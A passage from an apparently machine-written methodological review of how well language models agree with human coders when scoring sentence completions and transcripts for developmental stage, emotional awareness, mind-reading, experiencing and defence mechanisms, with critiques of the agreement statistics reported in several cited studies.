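AC1 is poorly suited to developmental coding, however. The coder who never assigns the rare code gets an AC1 of 0.95. If the code were Loevinger's E8, a rater who cannot recognise E8 at all would get a nearly perfect score. Kappa is 0 for this coder, which reveals the failure, but it is unstable when a code is rare. If the same coder correctly identified just one of the five texts and assigned the code to no others, kappa would rise to 0.32.

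Reporting two percentages for each level, recall and precision, is more informative. Recall is the share of texts humans placed at a level that the model also placed there. Precision is the share of texts the model placed at a level that humans also placed there. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting both with kappa. In the stage example, the model's recall for stage 4 is 21 out of 35, or 60%, and its precision is 21 out of 30, or 70%.

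### Missed and misapplied codes

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) shows how much these percentages can add. Medical students had coded a one-hour focus group in which four other students discussed a training tool. GPT-4o then decided whether each of 49 codes applied to each of 48 excerpts. The table shows all 2,352 decisions.

| | GPT-4o applied the code | GPT-4o did not apply it |
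|---|---|---|
| Humans applied the code | 94 | 28 ("misses") |
| Humans did not apply it | 57 ("misfires") | 2,173 |

Average agreement was 96%, but a model that never applied any code would have reached 95%. Based on the counts in the table, GPT-4o's recall was 77% and its precision was 62%, so the human coders had not applied more than a third of the codes that it did. Kappa averaged 0.71 across the codes and ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 49 codes, 48 passed the researchers' benchmark of 80% agreement, but only 33 passed their benchmark of 0.60 for kappa.

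For the codes that had failed a benchmark, the researchers then read the excerpts GPT-4o had miscoded. It tended to misapply codes for feelings and abstract skills. It marked "excitement" where students were describing features they would like, and it treated suggestions for the tool as things that had happened. It made some simple errors, such as failing to apply the code "history taking" to an excerpt with the words "being able to practice that history-taking". It also missed excerpts in which a student continued a point from the previous excerpt.

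These results come from a single conversation, and the humans had applied each code to only two or three excerpts on average, so the kappas for individual codes are very uncertain. The coders had also developed the codes from the same transcript and used quotations from it as examples, which may have made the task easier. Some apparent errors were not clearly errors, since many of the "excitement" excerpts did sound excited when the researchers reread them.

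When a model misses a text's level on a developmental scale, it assigns the text to a higher or lower one, so the direction of the errors also matters. In the stage example, the model rated 22 passages too low and 17 too high. Of the 35 passages the human coder placed at stage 4, it rated 14 too low.

### Surface and latent codes

*Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement statistics on a coding scheme that resembles developmental coding more closely. Each code combines the topic of a student's reflection, such as an assignment or a teammate, with one of four levels of abstraction: responding, relating, reasoning or reconstructing. The topic is a surface feature that a coder can usually read directly from the text, but the level is latent, so the coder has to infer it from how the student deals with the topic.

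Two human coders applied one version of the scheme to 92 responses and a revised version to 44 others. In the first round, three of the codes had 91% to 96% agreement and a kappa of 0. Judged by only one of these statistics, the codes would have looked either fine or useless. The coders read the excerpts and found that the codes were rare and that the scheme had no category for students' remarks about what "we" did, so one coder treated such remarks as personal and the other as being about other people. Webb and colleagues added a category for group experience and clarified the other two. Kappa for the basic code about other people rose from 0.22 to 0.55, although the new set of responses may account for some of the change.

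Webb and colleagues conclude that both humans and GPT-4.1, which they added as a third rater, agreed more on surface codes than on latent ones. Their percentages do not really support this. Every code has both a topic and a level, so the averages by topic and by level summarise the same codes, and the overall mean agreement between the two humans is about 90% either way. Their agreement does vary by level, from 80% for responding to 98% for relating, but relating was so rare that the coders mostly agreed on its absence. The revision is better evidence, because keywords and contrasts were enough to clarify the topics, whereas the levels needed whole example passages with an explanation of why each one belonged there.

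The study also used weighted kappa to check whether the coders' disagreements followed the supposed order of the levels. In the stage example, weighting raises kappa from 0.41 to 0.59 because most disagreements are between adjacent stages. In the student reflections, quadratic weights lowered kappa for responding from 0.45 to 0.31. Weighting lowers kappa only if the disagreements are, on average, further apart than chance would make them, so Webb and colleagues misinterpret the fall as a sign that distant levels were confused less often than adjacent ones. Their suggestion that the levels may be in the wrong order for these students is still reasonable. Researchers could run the same check on a developmental scheme, where a fall in kappa after weighting would suggest that raters were not treating the levels as a sequence.

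Human coders may also have information that the model lacks. One reflection described a patient called Leah who had eaten bad shrimp. The human coders knew from the course that Leah was an orange that students had treated in a role-play. A model given only the text would not have this information, so its disagreement with the humans would be weak evidence of how well it applies the coding scheme.

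### The range of people in the sample

Correlations and ICCs depend on how much the people in a sample differ, so a model that makes errors of the same size in two studies can look reliable only in the study where people differ more. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* separates reliability, in the narrow sense of how well an instrument distinguishes between people, from agreement, which is how close its scores are to being identical.

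Suppose the variance of a model's random error is 0.05, a typical error of a little over a fifth of a stage. In a sample that runs from teenagers to experienced leaders, the variance between people might be 0.45, and the ICC would be 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. In a sample of managers who are nearly all between 3/4 and 4, the variance between people might be 0.05, and the ICC would be 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50. Choosing texts that are clearly low or clearly high can also inflate a study's figures. The average difference in stages is useful to report alongside the ICC because it does not depend on the spread of the sample in this way.

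### Small samples

Even 100 passages leave considerable uncertainty. In the stage example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 71% for exact agreement and from about 0.27 to 0.56 for kappa. With 25 passages and the same proportions, the interval for kappa would be about 0.13 to 0.70. A test of that size could distinguish two prompts or models only if they differed greatly.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of tutoring transcripts, uses the bootstrap, a common way to get such an interval. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the rated items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With sentence completions, the program should draw people, each with all their completions, rather than single completions, because 3,600 completions from 100 people contain less information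 than one completion from each of 3,600 people.

### Why totals can agree better than single items

A person's average level can be much more reliable than the individual ratings behind it, because random errors partly cancel out. If a model's errors on single completions are independent and typically half a level in size, the typical error in the average of 36 completions is a twelfth of a level. Averaging over raters has a similar effect. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grade had a reliability of 0.57, and the panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.80.

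Averaging a person's ratings does not remove a consistent bias. A model that rates every completion half a level too high also gives every person an average that is half a level too high. Cutoffs between levels can also undo some of the benefit of averaging. With STAGES, human coders agree more often on whole protocols than on single completions, but on Loevinger's test their agreement on a person's overall level can be much lower than on completions. A study should therefore report a model's agreement on people as well as on completions, since the second cannot stand in for the first.

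### The human ceiling

Whether 61% is a good result depends on how often two trained human coders would agree on the same 100 passages. If they agreed on 63%, the model would be doing about as well as another coder, but if they agreed on 85%, it would be doing much worse. Agreement rates from other studies are a poor substitute, because those studies may have used easier texts or a wider range of levels.

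The fair comparison is between the model's average agreement with individual coders and those coders' average agreement with one another. An average or consensus of several coders contains less random error than one coder's ratings, so a model will usually agree better with the consensus than with any individual. Comparing the model's agreement with the consensus to the agreement between single coders therefore makes the model look better than it is.

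A model can agree with human coders more closely than they agree with each other, although human agreement is often called a ceiling. Suppose each coder's ratings consist of the correct level plus independent random error, and two coders' ratings correlate at 0.64. The ratings of someone who made no errors would correlate with each coder's at 0.80, the square root of 0.64. James also cites arguments that agreement between humans is not a hard limit on a model's performance.

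Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a benchmark around this comparison. Three trained annotators and 54 language models judged 1,994 answers to factual questions against a correct answer, giving 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a failure. The average kappa between pairs of humans was 0.801.

Models had to pass two tests. They first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of them reached it. Because a model can correlate well with humans while being much stricter, Han and colleagues then calculated its average kappa with the three annotators and compared this with the kappas between the annotators:

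*z* = (model's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Twenty-three models were within one standard deviation of the human average, and Han and colleagues call these "human-like". Four others were more than one standard deviation above it, so they agreed with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other. The remaining nine passed the correlation test but fell short on kappa. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

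Han and colleagues give two possible explanations for the four highest scores. The models may have made fewer random errors than the individual annotators, or they may have followed the majority view and missed subtleties that led people to disagree. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The boundary between human-like and other models is imprecise, because three annotators form only three pairs and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very uncertain. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the stated human average of 0.801, since a model with a kappa of 0.780 has a *z* of almost exactly 0. Checking an answer against a correct one is much easier than inferring a person's stage of development, so the list of models that passed is weak evidence of which ones could do developmental coding. The method would work well for developmental coding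 if several trained coders rated the same texts independently. It would not work with Madl and Cook-Greuter's test protocols, because their reference labels came from one expert.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Studies often describe kappa in words instead of comparing it with human agreement. The words mostly come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same records.

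In one group of 149 patients, the two neurologists gave the same diagnosis in 43% of cases, for a kappa of 0.21, which barely counts as "fair" agreement. One classed 56% of the patients as certain cases and the other only 30%, a difference that would matter far more to a patient than the label "fair".

Other authors use different labels and cutoffs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text from the University of York, gives both the scale and a later version that labels 0.61 to 0.80 "good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. The medical-education researchers required a kappa above 0.60. *Agreement Is Not Validity* uses 0.70 as a benchmark but does not treat it as a universal threshold, and *Measurement Without Validity* recommends at least 0.80 before a system goes into use. GPT-4o's average of 0.71 on the focus-group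 codes is above the 0.60 and 0.70 cutoffs but below 0.80.

The labels also leave out uncertainty. In the stage example, the kappa of 0.41 is "moderate", but its confidence interval extends well into "fair". Quadratic weighting raises the kappa for the same ratings to 0.59, which is almost "substantial".

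## Scoring sentence completions for stage

Researchers have used language models to rate single sentence completions, whole tests, and tests that another model filled in while playing a character. Exact agreement with the reference labels ranged from 36% to 100%. Much of this range comes from differences in the texts and labels. For example, two models that matched the reference label for every invented character agreed with human raters on only 46% of real people.

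### From three answers to a STAGES level

Bronlet applied O'Fallon's STAGES system with GPT-4o in *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, writing a separate prompt for each of the three questions that a STAGES coder asks about a completion. A program then combined the answers into one of the twelve levels:

| | Individual, passive | Individual, active | Collective, passive | Collective, active |
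|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Subtle | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Metaware (awareness itself) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

GPT-4o classified "My mother and I embrace each other's differences and encourage each other" as subtle, collective and active, which gives it a score of 4.5. Some errors change the score much more than others. Misclassifying this sentence as concrete would lower its score by two levels, to 2.5. Misclassifying its focus as individual would lower the score by one level, and misclassifying its stance as passive would lower it by only half a level.

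In the full system, coders choose from four stances: receptive, active, reciprocal and interpenetrative. Bronlet's prompt offers only "passive" and "active". This loses no levels, because the four options combine passive or active with individual or collective, as Murray explains, and GPT-4o answers the individual–collective question separately. But the prompt leaves out some guidance. A reciprocal sentence mixes both stances with the passive one dominant, and the prompt has no rule for deciding which one dominates. Its definition of "active" covers the subject starting an action or exerting influence, but omits taking ownership of or responsibility for something, which O'Fallon's coders also count.

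The prompt for collective focus relies on vocabulary. It lists "bus", "train" and "family" among the words that mark a collective sentence, though it adds that the model should follow the main focus when a sentence mixes both kinds. Human coders have a harder job because, as Murray notes, it is not obvious what "collective" means for an abstract idea.

### Tuning on 32 sentences

Bronlet chose the model and refined the prompts on 32 sentences that an expert had already scored. With the same first-draft prompts, seven models gave average levels from 3.5 to 4.9, compared with the expert's 4.0, and every model misplaced at least one sentence by 2.5 levels or more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was closest to the expert's, but Bronlet picked GPT-4o, which was next closest, because it could handle longer inputs. Bronlet then read the misclassified sentences and revised the prompts, sometimes by cutting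 instructions, because too many confused the model.

Bronlet set the temperature to zero to keep the answers stable. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. The answers still varied somewhat, so Bronlet proposed scoring each sentence ten times and taking the median. Bronlet chose ten by checking when extra runs stopped changing the median, but the evidence for that number is thin. The trend was flat in the series that started at ten runs but not quite flat in those that started at 15 or 20.

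The passive–active answers hardly varied between runs, and Bronlet concluded that a single run would be enough for them. But the published averages suggest that the answers were stable because GPT-4o answered "passive" for about 31 of the 32 sentences. Answers that are almost always the same are highly repeatable but can't help distinguish one level from another.

### Agreement on 58 new sentences

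For the final test, Bronlet used 58 sentences from earlier research. Weighted kappa with the experts' scores was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.89), which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

GPT-4o looks less accurate in the full cross-table of scores. It chose exactly the experts' level for 21 sentences (36%), with an unweighted kappa of only 0.21, and came within half a level for 44 (76%). The experts scored 26 sentences at 4.0, so a rater who always answered 4.0 would have had five more exact matches than GPT-4o.

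Weighted kappa is so much higher because the sentences range from 1.5 to 6.0 and GPT-4o usually placed them in the right part of that range. It is easy to tell "The thing I like about myself is nothing", at the bottom, from a long reflection on whether a good boss exists outside the eye of the beholder, near the top. For the 38 sentences that the experts put between 3.5 and 4.5, weighted kappa is only 0.24. Any rater's kappa would be lower over such a narrow range, but Murray estimates that 80% to 95% of people score at the middle levels, so a coder has to make most distinctions there.

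Each level corresponds to one set of three answers, which makes it possible to translate both sets of scores back into answers and compare them:

| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, subtle or metaware | 50 of 58 (86%) | 0.72 |
| Individual or collective | 43 of 58 (74%) | 0.45 |
| Passive or active | 32 of 58 (55%) | 0.01 |

On the passive–active question, GPT-4o agreed with the experts' levels no more often than chance. This barely lowers weighted kappa, because a wrong answer there shifts the level by only half a step. The largest errors came from the first question. The experts scored "A good boss is your friend" at 3.0, but GPT-4o classified it as concrete and scored it at 1.0.

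The 58 sentences are also less varied than their number suggests. Fourteen of them complete the stem "A good boss…", and seven of GPT-4o's 21 exact matches are similar descriptions of a considerate boss, such as one who "provides opportunities for learning".

### Labels from a different system

Experts scored these sentences using Cook-Greuter's system, not STAGES. Bronlet treats the two systems as interchangeable, citing Merckoll for 85% agreement between them. But 85% is the certification standard from the dispute over STAGES, and Merckoll argued in *An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System* that exact agreement between the two systems falls well short of it.

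Weighted kappa between STAGES and Cook-Greuter's system was 0.84 in the validation study that Merckoll and Murray debated. Human coders working from the two manuals therefore disagree fairly often, and GPT-4o would have missed some of the experts' labels even if it had applied STAGES perfectly. According to Murray, the systems differ mainly at the lowest and highest levels. For example, Cook-Greuter's coders give very low scores to swearing and outbursts of anger, while STAGES coders score only the three dimensions. Eighteen of the 58 test sentences are at these extremes, below 3.0 or above 4.5.

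So the 0.78 may understate how well GPT-4o follows O'Fallon's rules, but we can't tell from this design because no STAGES coder scored the test sentences. The same doubt applies to the passive–active result, since Cook-Greuter's coders never answered that question.

### Averages of ten sentences

Bronlet wanted to score groups rather than single sentences and expected the errors to balance out in averages. To test this, Bronlet drew 5,000 random sets of ten from the 58 test sentences, averaged the levels in each set and rounded the averages to the nearest half level. Weighted kappa between GPT-4o's averages and the experts' was 0.71, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.72.

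The interval is misleadingly narrow because all 5,000 sets come from the same 58 sentences and contain no more information than those sentences do. A different 58 could move all the results up or down together, and the interval doesn't account for that.

Agreement was also lower on the averages than on single sentences, although Bronlet expected it to be higher. Each set of ten sentences was drawn at random from a mixed pool, so the sets had similar averages, and averaging shrank the real differences between them as much as it shrank GPT-4o's random errors. Averaging also did not correct GPT-4o's tendency to assign lower levels than the experts did, with a mean of 3.41 against their 3.71.

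Averaging should work better on ten completions by one person, because people differ in their average scores. But the test sets combined sentences from different people, so the result is little evidence for or against Bronlet's conclusion that the method gives robust scores for individuals and companies.

### Whole protocols in Cook-Greuter's system

Madl and Cook-Greuter tested people's complete protocols, starting with the simplest method. They gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the full scoring manual and asked only for the person's stage. GPT-4o matched the expert's stage in 40% of cases, with errors of up to four stages, and o3 matched it in 45%, with errors of up to three. Choosing the most common stage every time would match the expert's stage for 36% of their 851 test protocols.

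That was a fairly crude use of a manual, because the models had to weigh all of a person's completions in one step and GPT-4o couldn't work through them before answering. Both models are also old by now. According to the paper's ethics statement, Madl and Cook-Greuter sent these outside models only example material from the manual, not participants' protocols, so it's unclear how directly the results compare with those of their own scorer.

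Their own scorer uses Qwen2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, which they trained further on material from the manual. An evolutionary algorithm then had the model write, vary and combine scoring rubrics, and kept those that best predicted the human labels on the 43,933 Loevinger completions. Each of the final 75 rubrics rates a completion from 1 to 10 on one quality, such as how far the motivation it expresses comes from within. A program averages each rubric's ratings over the person's 36 completions, and a statistical classifier, rather than the language model, turns the 75 averages into a stage.

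This scorer assigned the same stage as Cook-Greuter to 86.1% of the 851 people, with a 95% interval of 83.8% to 88.4% and a weighted kappa of 0.93. The same trained model reached only 59.2% when Madl and Cook-Greuter prompted it for the stage directly. They attribute the difference to the rubrics, but some of it probably comes from the classifier, which learned from Cook-Greuter's labels how to convert ratings into stages, a calibration the direct method lacked. Calibration isn't enough without good ratings, though, since a classifier that used only word counts reached 36%, and one that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, reached 37%.

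Madl and Cook-Greuter divided the people into ten groups and predicted the stages in each group with a classifier fitted on the other nine, so nobody's own label contributed to the prediction of their stage. Cook-Greuter had assigned all the labels, but in a second test a different scorer, trained by her company, rated 47 protocols from a meditation study without seeing the model's ratings and agreed with the model on 40 of them (85%). Cook-Greuter requires this level of agreement from certified coders, and the result is the strongest evidence so far that a model-based scorer can match them. With only 47 protocols, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

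In the main test, the scorer was weakest at the highest stage, where it correctly identified 20 of the 30 people at that stage. None of the 851 protocols came from anyone below Cook-Greuter's stage 3/4 (Self-Aware), so the test provides no evidence about how well the scorer performs at lower stages.

### A written test for Kegan's stages

Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco (2026), in *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, replaced Kegan's interview with 20 sentence stems, two for each of ten situations that the interview covers, such as feeling torn or losing something important. One stem puts the respondent in the situation ("If I am asked to compromise…") and the other puts someone else in it ("A person works very hard on something important, but it fails…"). The second kind is for people who give socially acceptable answers about themselves but reveal more when they reason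 about others.

Unlike the interview, the sentence completion test has no follow-up questions, so it cannot find the limit of a person's reasoning. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the stage as describing the answers rather than the person. They also use one transitional stage between each full stage and the next, where Kegan uses four.

They told each model to act as an expert in Kegan's theory, listed the possible stages by number, and supplied the stems and several people's answers. The model had to return each person's stage with a one-line explanation. The prompt did not define the stages, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, possibly from published scoring material. Dauphin and Siefert had got poor results with prompts this brief, though they used much older chatbots.

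### Invented characters and transitional stages

In their first experiment, Xiao and colleagues collected 23 short profiles from books and articles on adult development, including a teacher, a college student and an executive in transition. Each profile gave a stage and described how the person makes sense of things. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the 20 stems in character six times for each profile, producing 138 sets of answers. Twelve models, including Gemini, rated the sets, and two people rated a third of them. The table shows how often each rater chose the stage in the profile, and how often it rated a set too high or too low.

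| Rater | Correct, full stages | Correct, transitional stages | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 92% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 85% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 83% | 7% | 1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 96% | 82% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 98% | 76% | 9% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 70% | 13% | 1% |
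| GPT 5 Mini | 100% | 55% | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| Mistral 3 Large | 74% | 21% | 12% | 39% |
| Two human raters | 91% | 39% | 28% | 7% |

Nearly all the models recognised the full stages. They differed on the transitional ones, where most of the weaker models chose the stage above. These cases are hard because Kegan's stages are cumulative. A mixture of stage 3 and stage 4 reasoning fits both someone moving towards stage 4 and someone who has already reached it, so a rater with only the written answers has to guess. Mistral 3 Large was the exception to the upward pattern, and when it rated a set too low, it was off by almost a whole stage on average.

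The perfect scores rest on less evidence than 138 cases would suggest, because the cases come from only 23 profiles, 11 of them transitional. Each profile has six sets of answers, which are bound to resemble one another. Xiao and colleagues repeated the exercise with Loevinger's 36 stems, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro again got every profile right. The researchers take this as a sign that their shorter test keeps enough information, but perfect scores on both tests cannot show whether one is better than the other.

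### How the human raters compare

The human raters had a basic orientation to Kegan's theory and a brief rating guide. They rated 46 of the 138 sets, two from each profile, without knowing the intended stage. Their ratings never differed by more than half a stage, and when they did differ, Xiao and colleagues took the lower one. The final ratings matched the intended stage for 65% of the sets and were within half a stage of it for the rest.

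In the paper's main results table, the two human raters' kappa of 0.927 measures their agreement with each other, while the models' kappas measure agreement with the intended stage. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the human raters between DeepSeek V4 (0.95) and GPT 5.5 (0.91).

The figures are also different statistics. The table describes its kappas as quadratic-weighted, but the models' values match plain kappa. GPT 5 Mini, for instance, misscored 22% of the sets, always by half a stage. That gives a plain kappa of 0.73, which matches the published figure, and a weighted kappa of about 0.95. The human raters' plain kappa with the intended stage would be roughly 0.57, higher than only Mistral 3 Large's.

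These results don't show that the eleven models understand Kegan's stages better than people do, because the intended stage is only the one Gemini was meant to write, and nobody with full training in Kegan's scheme checked whether its answers fit. If Gemini's "3/4" answers read more like stage 4, the human raters were right to score them higher, and the models that returned 3/4 were matching Gemini's version of the stage.

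### Real people

For the second experiment, Xiao and colleagues recruited 83 people through email lists. Their average age was 32, and about 80% used a chatbot every day. They came from 19 countries, most often France. The stems were in English, so many were probably writing in a second language. The researchers asked them to write the first thought that came to mind and let them write anything from a single word to a paragraph.

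Three raters independently scored all the answers. The paper calls them "Kegan-trained", but they had the same basic orientation and brief guide as the raters in the first experiment. All three chose the same stage for 23 respondents, two agreed on 52, and all three differed on the other 8. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.31. The reference label was the majority's choice, or the middle rating if there was no majority.

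Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had both scored the invented characters perfectly, rated the same answers with the same prompt. Xiao and colleagues report a single set of results for the two models. Weighted kappa with the reference labels was 0.49. The ratings matched the reference labels exactly for 38 of 82 people (46%) and were within half a stage for 83%. The published percentages leave one person out.

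Based on the counts above, pairs of the three human raters agreed exactly on 49% of the people on average, so the models, at 46%, did almost as well as another rater with the same brief training. They did less well by weighted kappa. The three human pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, and the models were level with the pair that agreed least, even though a consensus label is normally easier to match than one person's ratings.

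The 83% is much less impressive than it looks, because a rater who answered 3/4 every time would have done about as well. At least two raters agreed on a stage for 75 of the participants, and 63 of those were at stage 3, 3/4 or 4, so that rater would have been within half a stage for 84% of the 75.

The models also rated people lower than the human raters did, with an average stage of 3.44 against 3.62. They gave 31 people a lower stage and 13 a higher one. Xiao and colleagues describe the models as slightly stricter, although participants' own chatbots, working from chat histories, gave much higher ratings than the human raters. The questionnaire result could equally mean that the human raters were lenient. In the first experiment, the human ratings were too high for 28% of the sets and too low for 7%, even though Xiao and colleagues had used the lower of the two ratings. Having a certified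 interview coder rate the same answers would help settle which group was closer to Kegan's scheme.

### Why invented characters are easier to rate

The human raters noticed that the invented characters were unusually consistent. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each of the 20 answers separately. It rated almost every answer by a stage 4 character at stage 4. Real people's answers varied much more in stage, as they do on Loevinger's test.

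A set of answers is far easier to rate when they all express the same stage. Suppose a model rates a single answer correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are split equally between the stage above and the stage below. If all 20 answers express the same stage and the errors are independent, the correct stage will be the most common rating about 95% of the time. A real person's answers differ in stage, so even a model that rated every one correctly would have to decide how to weigh them, and the prompt gave no rule for that.

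Gemini also had a description of the intended stage when it wrote the invented answers, though it was instructed to write plainly, and it then served as one of the raters. It may have recognised its own writing, but that cannot fully explain the raters' accuracy, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 were just as accurate. All three may have learned a similar textbook picture of each stage, which would make answers written from that picture easy for them to place, whereas real respondents have no such picture in mind when they finish a sentence.

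In the human data, Gemini's ratings of answers to "When both choices feel right…" were among the best predictors of the person's final stage. On three other stems, some people at stage 3 tended to give answers that looked like stage 4. One was "When what used to work no longer works…", perhaps because a stock reply about trying a new approach can sound like independent judgment.

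## Coding experiencing, defences and other psychological constructs

Few studies have tested model raters on developmental stages, but psychologists have tried them on many related coding schemes. Some of these schemes rank answers or people by maturity, and others require similar inferences. Agreement with human coders ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance. A plausible explanation is that agreement is high when the evidence for a code is explicit and in one place, and low when the rater has to infer the code from a whole transcript.

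### Emotional awareness

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale was one of the easiest schemes to automate and did not need a language model. People taking the test read a series of short scenes and describe how they and someone else would feel in each. Their answers are scored by level, from bodily sensations to single emotions to mixtures of emotions. If a friend wins a prize the test-taker wanted, "I'd feel sick" scores lower than "I'd feel jealous", which scores lower than "I'd feel jealous but pleased for her".

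The scale is based on a developmental theory, but human scorers rely mainly on the emotion words, so a program with a word list can score responses in much the same way. Herpertz, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness*, tested a German version of such a program on 208 people. Its scores correlated at 0.97 with hand scoring.

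### Understanding other minds

Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, used a test in which people read ten short stories and explain what a character was thinking or feeling. In one story, a visitor to a noisy Halloween attraction has her fingers in her ears, and an actor playing a ferryman slips her earplugs without dropping his raspy voice. The question is why she appreciated that he stayed in character. A correct answer must mention that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs, not only that he kept the experience fun.

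The coder's task is much easier than the test-taker's, because the test-taker has to make a subtle inference while the coder only checks one short answer against a detailed list of acceptable ones. Trained coders marked answers from 1,733 people aged 13 to 30. Given the marking scheme and no examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human mark 89.4% of the time. Always choosing the more common mark for each story would give about 64% agreement. Adding ten marked examples per story made almost no difference, but further training on 500 marked answers raised agreement to 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.83.

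BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached about 90% when the researchers trained a separate copy for each story. In *What is on your mind?* (2020), earlier text classifiers had also done well on 11,311 answers from children aged 7 to 14. Marking these answers therefore seems to depend largely on recognising a limited range of familiar replies.

The four human coders had each reached a kappa above 0.7 with the lead coder before they started, but two of them later drifted from the marking rules on some stories. Wang and colleagues had the trained GPT-4o mark those stories again, and the lead coder settled the cases where it disagreed with the human coder. GPT-4o's kappa with the lead coder was higher than the human coder's in six of nine comparisons. It was 0.93 on one story, where the human coder's was 0.58, and 0.64 on another, where the human coder's was 0.97.

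This comparison favours the model because it covers only stories on which the human coders had drifted. The kappas are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues say they cover only the disputed answers, but with two possible marks, the lead coder must disagree with either the human or the model on each of those answers, so the two could not both have high kappas. The kappas probably also include the undisputed answers and count them as agreement with a lead coder who may never have checked them.

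### Object relations

Dauphin and Siefert's prompts for rating how maturely a narrator understands people worked much better with detailed rules than without. Siefert, Dauphin and colleagues later trained models on two of the same scales in *From free association to free parameters* (2026). Emotional tone measures whether relationships in a story come across as warm and safe or as hostile and painful, and emotional investment measures how deep and committed those relationships are.

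Experts had rated nearly 2,000 narratives for each scale, mostly stories that young adults told about pictures. The reference label for each narrative was the average of the experts' ratings. Five small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, rated about 400 of the narratives using a short version of the rules. The researchers then trained the models on the other narratives and repeated the test. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the experts' ratings and the average of the five models' ratings.

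| Scale | Before training | After training | Within one point of experts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 0.69 | 0.91 | 97% |
| Emotional investment | 0.33 | 0.84 | 92% |

The results before training fit the explanation well, since a story's wording usually shows tone more directly than commitment. But training closed most of the gap on the same stories, and in the earlier study GPT-4 and Claude 2 had reached 0.66 on emotional investment when they knew only the scale's name. How hard a criterion is to infer therefore depends on the rater as well as the text.

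The figures after training may be a little high because Siefert and colleagues appear to have split the data by narrative rather than by person. The models may therefore have trained on other stories by people whose stories were in the test set.

### The Experiencing Scale

The Experiencing Scale measures how much clients in psychotherapy attend to their own inner experience. At level 1 of 7, clients talk about events as if they were not personally involved. At the middle levels they describe their feelings, and at the highest level they use newly noticed feelings to understand themselves. A transcript gets two scores, one for the client's most common level and one for the highest level reached.

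In *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) had several OpenAI models rate 79 transcripts from the scale's manual and compared the ratings with the manual's own. The small reasoning model o3-mini, with five examples in the prompt, reached an ICC of 0.67 for the typical level (95% interval 0.53 to 0.79) and 0.71 for the peak (0.58 to 0.81). A rater can establish the peak from a single passage but has to weigh the whole transcript for the typical level. The explanation therefore predicts higher agreement for the peak, but the difference here is far too small to count as support.

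These are consistency ICCs, so they would be just as high if o3-mini rated every transcript one level too high. Passages in a training manual are also likely to show the levels more clearly than ordinary therapy. Yim and colleagues warn that the models may have been trained on these passages, and recommend testing them on transcripts from outside the manual. The results are similar to those in *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), where model ratings of qualities such as empathy, rapport and disclosure correlated with human ratings at 0.66 on average.

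### Defence mechanisms

Defence mechanisms are mostly unconscious ways of warding off distressing thoughts and feelings. The Defense Mechanism Rating Scales rank about thirty of them by maturity. Humour is among the most mature, while denial (refusing to acknowledge something painful) ranks much lower.

In *Using LLMs as a clinician support for detecting defense mechanisms from psychotherapy transcripts*, Antichi and colleagues (2026) simplified the scheme to twelve defences at three levels of maturity. They applied it to the first two therapy sessions of "Annie", a woman with agoraphobia whose treatment began in 1982. A different pair of clinicians coded each session, working independently. All four were psychotherapists with at least five years' experience, but none was certified in the scheme. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same definitions, along with examples, signs to look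 for and advice on telling similar defences apart. The models had to quote the patient's words and explain their choice for every defence they found.

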